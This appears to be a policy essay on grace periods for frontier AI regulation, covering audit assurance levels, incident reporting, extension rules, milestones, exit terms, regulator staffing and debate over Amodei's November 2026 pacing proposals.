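Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information can't close this gap, because many details are properly confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. They propose independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, but warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. An AI regulator has no measure like a bank's capital ratio and no visible feature like a tanker's ballast tanks, so it couldn't supply the 30 and 60 percent figures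 in the invented example from its own knowledge.

Finally, governments compete for AI developers, as they do for banks, so a government could extend a grace period even if every developer was ready. Governments can also copy one another's rules, so a long grace period in one large jurisdiction could become the model for others. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

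### The developers' case for more time

Some safety measures take time, and the Commission's guidance on the EU code gives cybersecurity as an example. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved training of its next model from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the CEO, Dario Amodei, saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has one of the best records on voluntary commitments, so if it needed extra weeks, other developers may need months.

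But Anthropic found the time by delaying a model and did not ask for a rule to be postponed. A regulator could likewise let developers take as long as they like to build the protections for new models, provided they finish before training or release. Extra time is easier to justify for models that customers already use, since withdrawing them could disrupt hospitals or businesses that had done nothing wrong.

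Developers have a different argument for a grace period on audits, because nobody can yet carry out the most demanding ones. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the most that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, and the field also needs more auditors without a drop in quality. A law that required the highest level now would put every developer in breach, regardless of effort. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which would fit a phase-in well.

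Developers have a weaker case for extra time to report incidents or keep records. These duties need staff and procedures but no new technology, and large developers already have to report some incidents under state laws.

### Where to put the end date and who may move it

Legislators can write leniency into the law, or a regulator can promise it in guidance. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to correct if the regulator has misjudged how long a measure takes to implement. However, officials can extend the leniency by doing nothing, particularly if it has no end date, like the good-faith promise in the European Commission's guidance on the code.

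A date set in law is harder to move, as the EU's power to fine developers showed. But lawmakers who reopen a law to correct its date may also weaken it, as Colorado's did. The law could set the date and the duties and leave technical measures to guidance, which officials can update as models change. Legislators could still postpone the date, but only by a public vote.

If the law bans all extensions and a necessary test or standard doesn't exist by the deadline, the regulator must either punish companies for failing to do the impossible or quietly ignore the breach, which is worse than an open extension. The law could therefore allow extensions on grounds it names in advance, such as a missing testing method that developers have no power to delay. A company's own lack of preparation shouldn't count. Each extension could cover one duty, last a fixed number of months and lapse unless someone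 justifies it again, as American growers had to do for methyl bromide.

The supervising office, which recruited the signatories, is a poor choice to decide on extensions, because refusing them could lead to a wave of breaches that would embarrass it. A separate body would have less to lose by refusing, but it would know less about the technology and might take longer. Requiring the office to publish its evidence and the separate body to approve any extension would combine the office's expertise with the body's independence. Approval could still become routine if the body always trusted the office.

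### Duties to keep in force throughout

Developers should always have to report serious incidents, keep records and answer the regulator's questions, even during a grace period. India's loan relief and the EPA's pandemic relief showed that officials lose information without these duties.

In the invented example, a soft rule with five members removes more risk than the strict rule with three if it cuts each member's risk by more than 36 percent, because 5 × 0.36 = 3 × 0.6. If the regulator keeps enough duties in force to reach 40 percent, and all five developers still join, the grace year removes more risk than the strict rule even if the regulator never enforces the deadline. The regulator therefore gains more by choosing carefully what to relax than by trying to predict whether it will enforce the deadline.

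Developers can object that an incident report can be used as evidence against the company that files it. If reporting a serious incident leads to a fine, companies will define "serious" narrowly. A remedy modelled on the EPA's audit policy would reduce the penalty for breaches that a company reports and keep the full penalty for those it conceals. Lawsuits that may follow a report are harder to deal with, because protecting companies from them would encourage reporting but leave injured people without compensation.

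A ban on releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards also belongs among the fixed duties, since it addresses harm that a later fine can't undo. It is harder to apply than a reporting duty because people will disagree about which models are dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers such contested decisions unavoidable because so little is known about measuring the risks. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block models, because companies have too much at stake to weigh the risks on the public's behalf.

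### Milestones and a public record

Interim milestones like the Montreal Protocol's let a regulator find out early that a company is falling behind, and the Beijing experiment also supports gradual steps. For AI, the milestones could match the levels of auditing, with the lowest level applying from the start and the next from the end of the lenient year.

Milestones also create more dates to lobby over, and if companies can miss one without consequence, they learn that the last one may not be enforced either. Because AI changes so quickly, a technical target that officials set a year ahead may be out of date when it takes effect. Tying each step to the developer's next major release would avoid that problem and produce several checks a year. But it would also give developers a reason to call a new model an update to delay the next step, much as the owners of old power plants disputed what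 counted as a modification. Applying the next step at a release or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, limits what they could gain by doing so.

A public list could name each company using the leniency, the commitment it hasn't met and its promised date for meeting it. This would give researchers the record that the EU's lenient year lacks, and customers and investors could compare companies as they compared banks under Basel III. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He stands to gain from this account of Anthropic's influence, and the effect would work only for practices that recruits can see.

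Thieves could use the list to learn which company's security is unfinished, and publishing it might deter the reluctant developers that the leniency is meant to attract. Companies that complied on time would also see exactly how much extra time their rivals received. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish shortened or redacted findings and send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The same approach would work here, with the missing commitment made public and the details of the weakness kept confidential.

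### Companies that stay out or leave

In the invented example, the strict rule would remove 15.0 units of risk if all five developers joined, more than any version with a grace year. Pressing companies outside the code to join is therefore worth trying before offering them leniency. The Commission has a fair reason to question these companies more closely, because it knows less about how they comply, and that reason would still apply after the lenient year ended.

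The pressure to sign the code needs limits, because a code that companies can't realistically refuse isn't really voluntary. A company that doesn't sign but complies fully by another method should be able to satisfy the regulator and return to ordinary supervision. Otherwise the extra questions it faces are a penalty for not signing, which a court might not accept, and the regulator loses the chance to learn that another method works.

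Rules on leaving involve a similar trade-off. If companies can withdraw at any time, as under the EU code, some will sign up for the lenient year and then leave. The regulator could make a company that leaves early repay what it saved. In the earlier example of one developer's costs, a charge of 6 would have removed the gain from joining and leaving, but a developer that was certain of the deadline would then never have joined. Without the charge, two such developers would have removed 0.6 units of risk during the grace year. A charge is worth imposing only if the regulator expects it to keep more members than it deters.

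A milder option is to require notice, for example six months, before a company withdraws. The company then couldn't leave on the day an inspector arrived, and the regulator would have time to question it while its commitments still applied. The code could also require the company to explain publicly how it would meet its legal duties after leaving. A determined company could still leave under either requirement, so the law behind a code matters more than the code's exit rules.

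### Staff on the day the leniency ends

If a regulator starts hiring only after the deadline, the grace period lasts longer in practice. The regulator needs staff who can check whether developers did the work the extra time was for. The Privacy Shield gave members extra time to bring their contracts into compliance, but the officials running it never examined those contracts. The office could practise during the lenient year by asking one volunteer for complete evidence on a single commitment, testing the protection itself, and learning how many people and weeks the work takes.

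Hiring early costs public money before there is much to enforce, and AI safety experts are scarce and expensive. Licensed outside auditors could do some of the work. Brundage and colleagues want such auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors can discover a breach, but they can't fine a company or order it to stop. Dave Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties stand behind them. If a grace period ended with auditors in place but no official able to act on their findings, the rules would still not be enforced.

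### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei wants Congress to put frontier AI under binding rules, and his essay of November 30, 2026 sets out five principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay from that September, argued that capabilities must advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
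| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and government power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of employees |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones |
| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

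For the last principle, Amodei would now rather block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards than cap the computing power companies use for research, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, thinks this, combined with the power to block training, comes close to a licence to train.

Unlike a grace period, which delays a rule until companies are ready, the speed limit delays the use of a model until safety work has caught up. The proposal, as quoted by Lifland, lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Officials could therefore respond to new dangers without giving companies a way to get more time to comply, though a needlessly long wait could be hard to shorten.

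Amodei argues for a law because he thinks "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if every other developer behaved safely. The invented example with a careless developer leads to the same conclusion. He also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits. A company would then stay liable for harm it carelessly caused, even while a regulator was lenient with it.

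#### Objections from opposite directions

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argues big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A grace period wouldn't solve this problem, because a small firm would still face the same fixed costs a year later. A threshold that exempts less capable models would help more, although safety advocates reply that small models, especially downloadable ones, carry risks too.

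Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. As a first step, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car but offers only to slow down slightly. Lifland views the proposals more favourably but also wants a longer wait, and supports pausing AI research while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would protect America's lead with export controls on chips and tighter security.

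The AI Futures Project has estimated how much each step would delay dangerous capabilities.

| Step | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training, by contrast, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that the forecasting model understates this a little. These estimates are medians, and the model's uncertainty is wide. Still, they suggest caution about milestones based on the length of a delay, because a regulator that rewarded the longer of the two voluntary delays would probably be rewarding the less effective one.

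Karpf's objection is about motive. In September, he argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry shouldn't police itself, and observed that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. The November essay partly answers this criticism by asking for government power over training and releases, including Anthropic's own.

A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices complicates that answer. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, responded that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into policy language.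 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering such a text as a starting point suggested Anthropic would accept a weak compromise. Mowshowitz later agreed with the November essay on state laws and liability, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The draft bill and the November essay differ most on how dangerous a model must be before the government can stop it, which determines how strict the oversight would be.

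#### Turning the proposals into dates

In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and by early December no new law had passed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and plan to legislate on AI, but one policy scholar told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed. OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day as Amodei, but Parekh notes that it specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement.

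Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has worked out how pacing would operate, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone develops a better one first. This is a reason to settle the details before choosing a grace period, since companies can't prepare for a rule that hasn't been written.

The five principles would need different amounts of time. Companies could begin risk assessments and incident reports almost at once. The waiting period justifies even less delay, because a company complies by keeping a new model out of its research, and Anthropic started doing a short version voluntarily. Someone would still have to define which models are capable enough to be covered. Embedded evaluators need vetting and secure access, which might take months. The power to block training would have to start after an agency had time to hire people who can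 judge a model's dangers, and the law would need to fund that hiring from the day it passed.
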